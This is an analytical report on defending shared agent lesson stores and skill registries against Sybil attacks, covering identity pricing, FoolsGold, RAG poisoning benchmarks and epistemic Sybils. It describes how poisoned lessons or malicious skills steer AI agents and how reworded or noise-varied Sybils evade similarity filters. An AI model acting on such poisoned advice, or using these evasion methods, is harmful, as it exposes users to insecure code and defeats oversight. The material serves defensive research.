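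Sometimes an attacker doesn't need extra identities. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw agents. A skill is a small package of written instructions that teaches an agent one task, much like a long lesson. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that skills with more downloads appear higher in ClawHub's search results. A security researcher told The Stack, a technology news site, that he had pushed his own skill past 4,000 downloads because the registry never checked whether the same person was downloading it repeatedly. Raising the price of an identity doesn't help a store that makes this mistake until it stops counting the same person more than once.

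### How expensive would an identity have to be?

The post on GitcoinDAO gives a rule for when an identity system is good enough: forging identities has to cost more than the attacker can gain from them. A lesson store needs to include reuse in that calculation. Suppose an attack takes m identities at a price of p each. The attacker can use them on L lessons before the store removes them, and each lesson earns G. The attack loses money only if mp is greater than LG, so the price must satisfy

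p > LG/m.

If six identities can win on 100 lessons and each lesson earns the attacker $50, an identity has to cost more than $833 to make the attack unprofitable. Every phone number in the table costs far less than that. If the store catches the identities after two lessons, $17 is enough. Quick detection can therefore deter an attacker as effectively as a very large price increase, and it costs honest members much less.

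*Knowledge Transfer* adds up the cost of several checks, which probably overstates the price of a false identity. Anton Dek, who led the Cambridge study with Roozenbeek, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from popular services and sell verifications for the others cheaply. Three accounts that depend on the same phone number may therefore cost little more than one.

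A market could give a better estimate. The discussion on GitcoinDAO mentions Upala, a protocol that gives each identity a score in dollars and lets anyone cash in an account for that amount. If accounts are worth $100 and nobody cashes them in, forging one probably costs more than $100. If people start cashing in forged accounts, the score was too high. Somebody has to fund the payments, and the test wouldn't expose an attacker who expects to earn more by keeping the identity.

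All of this assumes the attacker wants a profit. A government that wants its malware on a particular company's machines may not care whether an identity costs $17 or $833.

### Making new accounts wait

The simplest way to make an identity harder to get is to ignore it until it reaches a certain age. ClawHub does this, but the wait is only a week, according to Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Skills That Don't Exist*. They studied an attack in which AI agents recommend skills that don't exist and somebody then registers a malicious skill under the invented name. They say registering the skill takes little effort because registries barely check who publishes. SkillsMP, another large registry, collects its skills from public GitHub projects, so a publisher there only needs a GitHub account.

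A waiting period delays an attacker but adds little to the cost of each identity. If the wait is a week, a script can register 1,000 accounts on Monday and use them all the following Monday, which is no longer than it would wait for one. An attacker who plans ahead can keep a stock of old accounts and avoid the delay.

Evidence from GitHub suggests that sellers do keep such stocks. About a third of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns that He and colleagues studied were active for only one day, and a waiting period might have stopped those. The accounts that starred projects in coordinated groups had lifespans similar to those of ordinary users, so age alone would hardly distinguish them.

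A store could also ask for a history of useful activity. Most of the suspected accounts would have failed this test, because 78% of them did almost nothing except give stars. They rarely joined discussions or proposed changes to other people's code, activities that are much harder to fake. But about 15% had more varied histories, and even checking by hand couldn't always show whether those accounts were genuine. The data end in 2024, before agents could do much of this work on their own. An attacker can now have an agent write plausible contributions for months, so a busy history is probably weaker evidence than it was.

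Old accounts also become worth stealing. The open Moltbook database contained the access tokens of every agent on the site. According to Wiz, anyone who found them could have taken over the agents with the most karma and used their reputations.

How much an honest newcomer loses by waiting depends on what they know. Someone who hits a bug on the day a software library changes may have the most useful lesson they will ever contribute. If the store ignores them for three months, other agents will have rediscovered the fix many times before their lesson counts.

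### Why honest newcomers end up paying

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that this problem extends beyond one kind of rule. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), they modeled a large community in which people meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up a name's history. In each round, some people leave and others arrive, and anyone can abandon their name and return under a new one for free.

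If established members treat newcomers well, a cheater can cheat, drop the damaged name and be treated well again under a new one. Threatening to punish the old name doesn't deter the cheater, who will never use it again. The community can protect itself only by making a new name less valuable than an old one. Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a good record. They prove that, with many players and a small chance of mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

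Suppose a cheater gains g before the community notices, a new name carries a fee of c, and a newcomer loses d in value during the period of distrust. Cheating and starting over under a new name is unprofitable only if c + d is greater than g. If names are free, c is zero and d alone has to exceed g. Honest newcomers lose d too, because the community can't tell them from returning cheaters.

Suppose 1,000 people join a lesson store in a year and ten of them are attackers who could each gain $50 from a bad lesson. Deterring them requires a period of distrust that costs each newcomer at least $50. The other 990 people would together lose at least $49,500 to keep the attackers from gaining $500. That is a large loss for stopping ten people, but it may still be worthwhile, since a lesson that leaks passwords can cost its victims far more than it earns the attacker.

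Wilson's proposal for cq includes a mild form of dues. New contributors could propose lessons but not review them. Experienced contributors would review lessons for their own organization's store, and only trusted reviewers would decide what enters the global commons. Reviewers would lose these privileges if other users often flagged the lessons they approved. But these restrictions apply only to reviewing, so they impose almost no dues on a newcomer whose confirmations count in full.

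Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives to distrusting newcomers. One is an entry fee, which lets a community trust newcomers from the start but shuts out anyone for whom membership is worth less than the fee. The other is to give each person a single name that they can't replace.

### Deposits and "pay to pollute"

A deposit is an entry fee that honest members get back. The contributor puts up money with each lesson or account, and the store keeps it if the lesson turns out to be false or malicious. Blockchain projects call this staking and the confiscation slashing. An honest newcomer loses only the use of the money for a while, but a $100 deposit is a real barrier for a student and almost nothing for a company.

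Wilson objects that a rich attacker can treat lost deposits as a business expense, a risk he calls "pay to pollute". His example is a company that keeps submitting the advice "Always use our API". If the deposit is $100 and the store catches 30% of such lessons, each submission costs the company $30 on average. That is little to spend on advertising if a successful lesson brings in $10,000 of business.

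Wilson replies that a deposit should be one signal among many and count for less than human review or independent confirmation by other contributors. He says the store should also flag anyone who contributes a disproportionate share of the lessons on one subject. He suggests making it cheap to confirm an existing lesson but expensive to introduce a new one.

The first part is sensible for deposits, but it doesn't solve the Sybil problem. If confirmations outweigh deposits, an attacker will fake the confirmations, and the store still has to establish that they are independent. The suggestion about prices would make faking them easier. Suppose a contributor must deposit $100 to propose a lesson and nothing to confirm one. An attacker with six accounts can propose a lesson with one, confirm it with the other five, and reach cq's maximum score with only $100 at risk. If every confirmation also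 required a $100 deposit, the attacker would risk $600.

Even a small deposit for confirming a lesson might deter honest members, who get little in return for confirming. A high charge for submitting new lessons could also discourage the obscure ones that make a store useful, such as a fix for a bug in a payroll format, because a contributor may reasonably doubt that anyone will ever need them.

The store also needs a reliable way to decide who loses a deposit, but reviewers can't rerun the session behind a lesson. If the store relies on flags from other members instead, an attacker with enough identities can flag honest lessons and make their contributors lose their deposits. Deposits work best for lessons that somebody can test, such as a claim about what a public interface returns.

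### Puzzles and vouching

Computational puzzles like Douceur's are usually called proof of work. Requiring one at sign-up puts a small price on each identity, though it can't cap the number of identities. If renting one processor core costs five cents an hour, a puzzle that takes a core ten minutes costs less than one cent. To match the $4.93 price of a Japanese phone verification, the puzzle would have to take about 99 hours on one core, or more than 12 hours on all eight cores of a laptop. Few honest newcomers would leave a laptop running that long to join a lesson store. An attacker who controls hacked computers would pay nothing for the computation.

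With vouching, a new contributor needs to know an existing one instead of paying to join. Someone with colleagues in the store can join easily, while a stranger with an excellent lesson may have no way in. An attacker's effort goes mainly into getting the first few identities admitted, because those can then vouch for the rest.

Limiting how often members can vouch slows this down. Suppose each newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, and each member can vouch twice a year, starting a year after joining. An attacker who starts with three identities has six vouches, enough to admit two more. The total grows to five after one year, eight after two, and 35 after five. Eight is already enough to outvote the five honest endorsers of the payroll lesson. The same limit prevents an honest community from growing by more than two-thirds a year, so the store can't tighten the rule much without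 severely restricting its own growth.

People may also vouch for strangers in return for a favor. He and colleagues describe GitHub users who have set up exchanges and messaging groups to star one another's projects. The participants are all real people with real accounts, but their stars aren't honest judgments of the projects. A store can make vouching riskier by penalizing members whose recruits misbehave, but this also makes honest members more reluctant to vouch for anyone they don't know well.

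### Verified organizations

A store can also accept only organizations that have proved who they are, for example with registration documents and control of a web domain. This worked well for Tertulino and colleagues' simulated hospitals, where a licensing authority checked identities. Ordinary company registration is a much weaker test, because anybody can form a company and the registry has no reason to check whether the owner already has ten others.

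The Chinese laboratory MiniMax apparently did something like this. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company that didn't disclose the relationship and had no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. A store that checked the shell company's registration would have found a real business and counted it separately from MiniMax.

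Fake organizations are more useful to an attacker if the store gives organizations more weight than agents. Wilson suggests that a lesson confirmed by three agents at three independent organizations may deserve more confidence than one confirmed by 800 agents at two organizations. That is reasonable if the three really are independent, but an attacker could also outweigh the 800 agents by registering three companies, which would cost £150 in British registration fees at the 2024 rate.

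Strict checks keep out many honest people. A hobbyist or freelance developer may have no company to register, which is presumably why Wilson's design lets individuals nominate lessons directly. But any easier route will attract attackers. Anthropic offered special access to students and teachers, security researchers, and startups, and found that fraudulent accounts exploited these routes more than any others. It has since tightened its checks on all three.

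A store could save its strictest checks for accounts that look suspicious. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Most honest customers never have to show a document. This approach requires enough data to spot suspicious accounts. Anthropic can examine payments and millions of requests, but a lesson store may have only a few confirmations from each account.

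### One credential per person

A personhood credential is the closest modern equivalent of Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable name. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government or private organization, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. The applicant's phone or computer then stores a secret. When the person joins a service, the device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. It also calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the name of the service. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so a second registration fails, but their pseudonyms at different services can't be linked.

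To get a credential, an honest newcomer has to visit an issuer or provide documents once, and can then join many services without giving any of them a name. That requirement is a serious obstacle for people without papers or a nearby issuer. An attacker can't produce more identities with a script and has to find more people. But if a store accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to register five times.

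The larger weakness is that people can sell or rent their credentials. Better identity checks don't prevent this because the person who takes the check is genuine. *Knowledge Transfer* treats the offer "I'll buy your identity from you" as a separate danger that remains even in a perfect identity system, so it adds the cost of bribery to the cost of forgery.

People can already be hired to pass a check on someone else's behalf. Anthropic uncovered a network of more than 20 dating apps in which AI personas posed as real users. The operator also hired real people, roughly one for every three personas, and paid them per task to make live video calls and follow customers on social media so that the service would seem authentic.

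Because people can't get a second credential, a permanent ban should discourage them from renting theirs out, but only if they want to use the service themselves. Most people will never contribute to a store of programming advice, so they would lose nothing if banned and may rent out their one pseudonym for a few dollars. A ban across many services would deter more people, but those services would have to connect each person's pseudonyms, which the credential is designed to prevent.

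Even a personhood credential that nobody could rent would limit only the number of people, not the number of agents each person runs. If all 17,000 owners on Moltbook had held one, the site could still have had 1.5 million agents, all of them voting. The credential can limit votes only if the store connects each agent to the person behind it.

### Tying an agent to its operator

An agent credential connects an agent to its operator. The operator signs a digital statement that a particular agent acts on their behalf, and the agent attaches the statement to every lesson and endorsement. The store checks the signature and can group a thousand agents under one operator. An honest operator only has to set this up once. An attacker who wants another separate voice needs another operator identity, not just another free access key.

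The credential is therefore only as hard to fake as the operator identity underneath it. Wilson wants contributors to prove who deployed an agent and which organization it belongs to, and the proposal considers two ways to do so. One is a login in which a company such as Google confirms who the user is. The other is decentralized identifiers, which people create and control without relying on a single company. Anyone can create as many of these identifiers as they like. A store can use them to confirm that the same party signed two messages, but not that two identifiers belong to different parties. Decentralized identifiers make false identities harder to create only if each one is tied to something scarce, such as a personhood credential or a hospital license.

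Theft gets around the arrangement. In one group of break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the attackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If a thief steals a key that can sign endorsements, the store will attribute the thief's endorsements to the victim. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage, and a store can cancel a stolen credential as soon as the owner notices the theft. Neither measure helps when a genuine agent has learned a false lesson from a poisoned web page.

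An operator can also share a credential willingly. Anthropic found an account that looked like a single customer but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If a reseller like this signed its customers' endorsements, a store would count them all as one party.

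## Can similar contributions reveal one contributor behind many accounts?

An attacker with a shell company or a rented credential gets past the identity checks made when an account joins. A server can also monitor what its accounts do afterward. If fifty accounts keep sending nearly the same lessons, one party may be running all of them, and the server can reduce their influence without identifying that party.

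The standard example is FoolsGold, a defense for federated learning that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They reasoned that honest clients train on different data, so their updates point in different directions, while Sybils with a common goal have to keep pushing the model in the same direction. Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, FoolsGold doesn't need an upper limit on the number of attackers.

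### Two Sybils against one honest client

Fung and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a small scale. Ten honest clients trained a model to read handwritten digits, each holding examples of a single digit. The Sybils joined with pictures of 1s that the attacker had labeled as 7s. The server used plain averaging.

| | No attack | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
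| 1s read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils among twelve clients are a 17% minority, but only one honest client held any 1s, so the Sybils outnumbered it two to one on the 1s, which were their only target. The other nine honest clients had no data that could correct the mistake. The payroll lesson has the same weakness.

### How FoolsGold sets each client's weight

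The server first adds up all the updates that client i has sent since training began, which gives one vector, Hᵢ. It uses the sum because a single update is a poor guide to a client's aim. Each client trains on a small random batch of its data in each round, so even two Sybils with identical data can send rather different updates. Over many rounds these random differences mostly cancel and the common aim remains.

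Next, the server compares every pair of clients by cosine similarity:

cs(i, j) = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (|Hᵢ| |Hⱼ|).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison ignores length because an attacker can change an update's length freely, whereas changing its direction weakens the attack. It also gives more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's answers, which the server estimates from their size in the model's last layer. Otherwise the attacker could make Sybils look different by changing parameters that have no effect on the answers, such as those for picture corners that are always black.

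An honest client can resemble the Sybils by accident, especially if it holds data on the digit under attack, so the server applies a step that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to any other client. Whenever vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, the server multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ. This lowers the similarity scores of an honest client that resembles the Sybils less than they resemble one another.

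The client's provisional weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity:

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cs(i, j).

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one client keeps its full influence. A final step pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. It replaces each α with

κ(ln[α/(1 − α)] + 0.5)

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. In the experiments κ was 1. At that setting any weight under about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight over about 0.62 becomes 1. The server then multiplies each client's update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

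This invented example has three Sybils and three honest clients, A, B and C. Each pair of Sybils has a similarity of 0.98. A holds data on the targeted digit and has a similarity of 0.65 to each Sybil. B and C have a similarity of 0.20 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.10.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | One minus that | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
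| Each Sybil | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Plain averaging would have given the Sybils half the total weight, while FoolsGold gives them none. A's pardoned similarity is 0.65 × 0.65/0.98, or 0.43. Without pardoning, A's final weight would have been only 0.25, even though A may be the only client that can contradict the attack.

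The last step is necessary because small leftover weights add up across many Sybils. A leftover weight of 0.025 hardly matters for three Sybils, but 990 of them would have a total weight of almost 25, while ten honest clients can have a total of at most ten.

### What the experiments found

Fung and colleagues ran that extreme case, with 990 Sybils against ten honest clients on the digits. FoolsGold stopped the attack, but the attack succeeded when they removed FoolsGold's final step. In a separate test they added up to nine Sybils to the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum did badly even though they gave it the exact number of Sybils. The honest clients each held data for only one digit and differed so much from one another that Multi-Krum discarded them and kept the Sybils. FoolsGold resisted the attack however many Sybils they added. Extra Sybils help FoolsGold because each one gives the server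 another near-match to find.

The method also worked on photographs of faces, records of network traffic and Amazon product reviews. Fung and colleagues tested five Sybils on the digits with every pair of a true digit and a false one, and the most successful attack made the model misclassify 2% of the targeted digits.

Honest clients often have similar data, so their contributions might look alike too. Fung and colleagues tested this with five Sybils, varying both the honest clients' data and the Sybils' data from one class each to an even sample of all classes. In every combination, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets, for both digits and faces. Honest clients with similar data still drew different random batches, and the false labels made the Sybils resemble one another more than the honest clients did.

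An attacker can't escape by mixing in honest examples either. When 20% to 80% of the Sybils' data was poisoned and the rest was correct, the model misread at most 0.3% of the targeted digits on average. The long history helps because the honest data varies from round to round, while the poisoned data always pushes in the same direction.

### How attackers avoid looking alike

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and it sometimes penalized the wrong client. On the network-traffic data, it penalized an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker. In another test, one malicious client tried to make the model read any picture with a white pixel in the corner as a 7. The attack failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model had become bad at recognizing real 7s. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a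 rule for small numbers of attackers. Multi-Krum, set to expect one bad client, worked well alongside it.

A cleverer attacker can coordinate the differences between Sybils. Suppose the attacker wants two Sybils to each contribute the update (1, 0), where only the first number affects the attack. One sends (1, 3) and the other sends (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they seem to be working against each other. But the two updates add up to (2, 0), the same total as two copies of (1, 0).

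This attack beat FoolsGold on the digits when the server compared all parameters equally. It failed when the server compared only the most important 10% or fewer, because the added numbers were in parameters that didn't matter. But when the server compared only about 1%, honest clients also began to look like colluders.

The Sybils can also calculate how similar their updates are and send a poisoned one only when the similarity is low. In a test with two Sybils, FoolsGold caught the attack whenever their similarity limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01, they escaped detection but rarely attacked, so the attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest client who opposed them. That is a burden if identities are expensive, but at 26 cents per American phone verification, ten would cost $2.60.

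Tertulino and colleagues ran the most useful later test, on their simulated hospitals. They scored the model by how often it ranked a patient who died above one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. With FoolsGold, the model scored 0.889 without an attack and 0.888 against identical Sybils, even when these were 60% of participants. Against ten Sybils trained on real records with reversed outcomes, it scored 0.892 with FoolsGold and 0.186 with the median.

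Next, each Sybil added its own random noise, which lowered the expected similarity between Sybils from 1 to 0.5. The ten honest hospitals' contributions were now more similar to each other than the Sybils' were, because their patients die of similar causes, so FoolsGold penalized the hospitals. Five Sybils joined in round 10 with about a third of the total weight, and by round 26 they had all of it. The score fell to 0.464.

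Tertulino and colleagues left out FoolsGold's comparison by important parameters, so they didn't test the full method. That comparison might not have helped much, because the noise also affected important parameters. Fung and colleagues also never claimed that FoolsGold stops this kind of attack. They designed it for an attacker with a specific goal, such as getting 1s classified as 7s, whose attack weakens when the Sybils' updates diverge. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send almost any large random vector, so varying the vectors doesn't weaken the attack. Smaller amounts of noise defeated the median but didn't get past FoolsGold, so the attacker has to know which defense the server uses.

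Privacy protections can prevent the server from comparing contributions. With secure aggregation, clients encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total. This protects honest clients' data but leaves the server with nothing to compare, and Fung and colleagues assume that the server doesn't use secure aggregation. Differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its own update, is less of an obstacle because the server still receives individual updates. Sybils can skip the noise, or they could add a lot of it and appear to be especially careful about privacy.

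### Why honest lessons look alike

To compare lessons in this way, a store first has to convert them into vectors. An embedding model does this by turning each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. But the two facts FoolsGold depends on are much less true of prose.

Changing an update's direction usually weakens a targeted attack, but an attacker can reword a lesson without changing its advice. A language model can easily write "turn off certificate checks for this server" in a hundred ways, all of which lead to the same insecure connection.

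Lessons from honest members should also agree. The payroll bug has one correct fix, so the five members who found it have to write much the same lesson. If their agents run the same model, even the phrasing may match. Two lessons can be alike because one party wrote both, because both agents read the same web page, or because each agent hit the bug on its own. The text alone doesn't show which happened.

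FoolsGold's formula could therefore make the payroll vote worse. Suppose the five honest members submit one lesson each, with a similarity of 0.95 to one another. The attacker asks a model to vary the wording of six false lessons, which lowers their similarity to one another to 0.90. The similarity between an honest lesson and a false one is 0.80. Before rescaling, each honest lesson has a weight of 0.05 and each false one 0.10. After rescaling and the final step, the weights are 0.5 and 1. The attacker's share of the vote rises from 55% (six votes against five) to 71% (six against 2.5). Tertulino and colleagues saw the same failure in the hospitals.

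A contributor's history also helps less in a lesson store. The digit-reading clients each sent 3,000 updates, enough for random differences to cancel out, but a typical member of a lesson store may write three lessons in a year, on three different subjects.

### Rewording gets past the filter and persuades the reader

Researchers have tested reworded falsehoods in retrieval systems, which search a collection of texts and give the best matches to a language model to answer a question. A lesson store works in much the same way. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) created groups of six passages that all supported the same false answer. A small language model wrote the passages in varied wording, and a larger one checked that they supported the false answer. On average, two passages in a group shared 32% of their combined vocabulary.

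They compared these groups with six near-identical copies of one passage. A filter that flagged pairs with at least 60% of their words in common caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups. Embeddings did better, but at a price:

| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Copied groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
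| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise only when there are few comparisons. Fifty honest lessons on one topic make 1,225 pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 1.8% would flag about 22 of them. The rate would probably be higher in a real store, because honest lessons about one bug state the same fact, whereas Lee and Kim measured false alarms on passages about the same topic.

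Another filter looked for text that was unusually predictable to a language model, and it caught more than 95% of both kinds of group. That could work in a collection written by people, but in a store where agents write everything, honest lessons are likely to be just as predictable.

Rewording also made the false answer more convincing. Lee and Kim gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions: six planted, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were copies, and 22.8% of the time when they were reworded and so looked like six sources. The copies still did damage, since the model answered correctly only 16.4% of the time, but it mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

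This comparison used a single model and a mix of passages that strongly favored the attacker. In a more realistic test, where the planted passages had to compete for a place in the search results, five older models gave the attacker's answer 15% to 22% of the time, compared with about 1% without planted passages.

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tried to detect an attacker's passages by their agreement with one another. An attacker can vary the wording, but every passage has to be relevant enough to the question to be retrieved and has to support the same claim, so the passages should still form a tight cluster. The defense, CoordGuard, multiplies the similarity of each pair of retrieved passages by the relevance of the less relevant one. It links pairs with unusually high scores, then deletes the most suspicious cluster before the model reads the passages.

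In the main test, the attacker planted three passages per question and the search returned five. When those five included at least one planted passage, the undefended model gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time, and CoordGuard cut this to 16.7%. But on unattacked questions, CoordGuard reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 19.2%. It deleted passages on 90% of those questions, because good passages about the same fact also form clusters. Most of the lost answers came from questions where the only passages with the right answer were in the deleted cluster.

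Li and colleagues also tested a cautious version that deletes a cluster only if it looks abnormal compared with clusters in clean results. This kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the attacker still succeeded 33.1% of the time. Across seven embedding models, CoordGuard's score ranked an attacked question above a clean one 66% to 74% of the time (chance would be 50%). Li and colleagues note that geometry can be used to check whether contributions are coordinated, but not whether they are true.

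Always deleting the cluster would badly damage a lesson store, because it would also remove honest reports that agree, which the store is meant to collect. The cautious version might be worth using to choose which lessons a human reviewer sees first, since a false alarm there would take a few minutes of the reviewer's time but wouldn't remove a correct fix.

### Making near-copies share one weight

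A store can make similar lessons split a single share of influence, however many there are, without deciding which are fake. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) developed a general method for this in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, with social media feeds as their main example. It extends *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) from points in ordinary geometric space to items compared by any measure of distance.

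The method starts with a cutoff distance r and links every pair of items closer than that. Items with exactly the same links form a class. Each class gets an equal share of the total weight, and its members split that share equally. Any single cutoff would be arbitrary, and an attacker could place copies just outside it. The method therefore averages the result over all cutoffs from zero to a maximum, α, beyond which two items count as unrelated. (This α has nothing to do with FoolsGold's weights.)

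Take four unrelated lessons, one of them the attacker's. The attacker adds 20 reworded versions, and any two of the 21 are 0.05α apart. If every lesson counted equally, the attacker would have 21 of 24 shares, or 87.5%. Under Berriaud and colleagues' method, the versions count separately only for cutoffs below 0.05α, which is 5% of the range. For the other 95% they form one class among four and get a quarter of the weight. The attacker's total is

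0.05 × 87.5% + 0.95 × 25% = 28.1%.

With a million versions it would be 28.75%. All that extra text gains the attacker less than one percentage point.

Berriaud and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind exists no matter how many near-copies an attacker adds. But their general formula is too loose to be useful here, because the limit it gives grows with the square of the number of original items and is above 100% for this example. Better evidence comes from their simulated feeds, in which the attacker's share leveled off as the campaign grew.

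One of those feeds had 26 posts, including six similar ones from independent users, and an attacker added 20 variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's posts took up nearly half the feed. The new weights reduced their share to about that of a few independent posts, but also discounted the six honest users' posts. Berriaud and colleagues say this is unavoidable if the distance measure can't distinguish real agreement from organized agreement.

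This makes the method much better suited to choosing which lessons to show than to deciding which fix is right. An attacker with 20 versions of one lesson could fill all five places in cq's default search results. Weights that copies can't inflate would leave room for other advice, and honest members would lose little if the store showed only one of their five matching reports. In the payroll case, though, the weights would reduce five honest reports and six false ones to roughly one voice each. That is better than losing six to five, but an attacker could get the same result with a single account.

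The distance measure also has to distinguish lessons that are worded alike but give different advice. "Set the timeout to 15 seconds" and "set the timeout to 1500 seconds" may be very close in an embedding, even if the first fixes a problem and the second causes one. If the store treated them as near-copies, the bad advice would reduce the weight given to the good advice.

### Timing, infrastructure and shared endorsements

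Endorsements contain no text, so none of these comparisons applies to them. The store has to check the accounts instead, as Anthropic did to find fraudulent accounts and as He and colleagues did to find fake GitHub stars.

Comparing accounts by what they do has also become the usual approach in research on coordinated social media campaigns, partly because individual posts are now so hard to judge. Berriaud and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a bot network whose posts the best text classifiers couldn't distinguish from human writing. Researchers look for accounts that share the same posts and links, use the same hashtags in the same order, perform similar sequences of actions, or are active at the same times.

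Shared endorsements are probably the most promising of these signals for a lesson store. Suppose a store has 10,000 equally popular lessons and each member endorses 20. Two unconnected members would share an average of 0.04 endorsements (20 × 20/10,000). If six accounts all endorsed the same 20 lessons, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Real lessons aren't equally popular, so a match on a lesson that few members endorsed should count for more. A common way is to divide the number of members by the number who endorsed the lesson, then weight the match by the logarithm of the result. In a store of 10,000 members, a match on a lesson with 3,000 endorsers has a weight of ln(10,000/3,000), or 1.2. A match on the payroll lesson, with 11 endorsers, has a weight of 6.8.

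Timing is weaker evidence among agents than among people. When a popular library releases a version that breaks existing code, thousands of honest agents may confirm the same fix within an hour. Many agents also run on schedules, so they are active at the same minute every night. Shared internet addresses can also mislead, since unrelated companies rent servers from the same cloud providers.

Behavioral signals will also flag honest colleagues. Twenty agents at one company use the same software, hit the same bugs and connect from the same network. That would be a terrible reason to ban them, but a store may still want to group them when it counts voices. Behavioral signals are more useful than text here because they can point to common control, while similar wording often means only that two lessons are about the same thing. The worst mistakes would be grouping strangers with similar jobs,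 such as two freelancers who both maintain payroll software. A store can limit the harm by discounting suspicious accounts gradually.

Collecting this evidence reduces honest members' privacy. The store has to record when and from where each agent connects, and everything it endorses, which can reveal a lot about a company's software. As with secure aggregation, hiding this information protects honest members but also makes Sybils harder to detect.

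An attacker who knows about the checks can use new accounts for every lesson, so that no two accounts share more than one endorsement. The accounts can also endorse a few popular lessons as camouflage. But attacking 100 lessons with six new accounts each time costs $156 in American phone verifications, compared with $1.56 for reusing the same six accounts.

That is still cheap if each lesson earns the attacker $50. But the attack is now much easier to deter, because the break-even price per identity falls from $833 to $50/6, or $8.33. A Japanese phone verification costs $4.93, and a small deposit would cover the remaining $3.40.

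## How much evidence is it when many agents agree?

Suppose the five members who endorsed the payroll fix are all honest. Each of their agents may have hit the bug, tried several fixes and found the one that works. But all five agents may have read the same forum post, or four may have read the first member's lesson and agreed with it. The store records five endorsements in every case.

If the forum post is wrong, all five members who relied on it are wrong too. Checking identities doesn't help, because the members really are five different people with one agent each.

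### When another report adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a precise definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the truth about some question, such as whether a fix works. Let R be the reports that a store already holds, and Z a new one. Z is an "epistemic Sybil" if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. If it is zero, a reader who knows R and reasons correctly will never change their beliefs about Θ after reading Z.

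An epistemic Sybil multiplies the apparent support for a claim, whereas an ordinary Sybil attack multiplies identities. Even an honest agent can produce an epistemic Sybil by translating or shortening an existing lesson. Whether a lesson counts as one depends on what the store already holds. The first lesson based on the forum post adds whatever evidence the post contains, but a second lesson that repeats the first adds none.

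An evidence root is the original observation or document that reports trace back to. If five agents each hit a bug themselves, their reports have five roots, but if they all read about it in the same post, their reports have only one.

Language models complicate this because they bring knowledge from their training. An agent asked only to rephrase a lesson may notice a mistake and correct it from memory. Its report then adds information even though the agent consulted no new document.

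### Why the reports can't reveal their origins

Bara proves that a store can't always distinguish copying from independent confirmation by looking at the reports. The proof needs only two reports. Suppose a lesson is equally likely to be right or wrong, each report on it is correct with probability p = 0.7, and both reports say the lesson is right.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the lesson is right is 0.7. If the second agent tested the lesson independently, the probability is

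p² / [p² + (1 − p)²] = 0.49/0.58 = 0.845.

The store receives the same two reports in both cases, so a fixed rule has to give the same answer, q, in both. The two correct answers are 0.145 apart, so q must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one case. For any p between one half and one, the unavoidable error is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

Choosing q at random doesn't lower this error on average. The proof also lets the store know p exactly, which a real store wouldn't.

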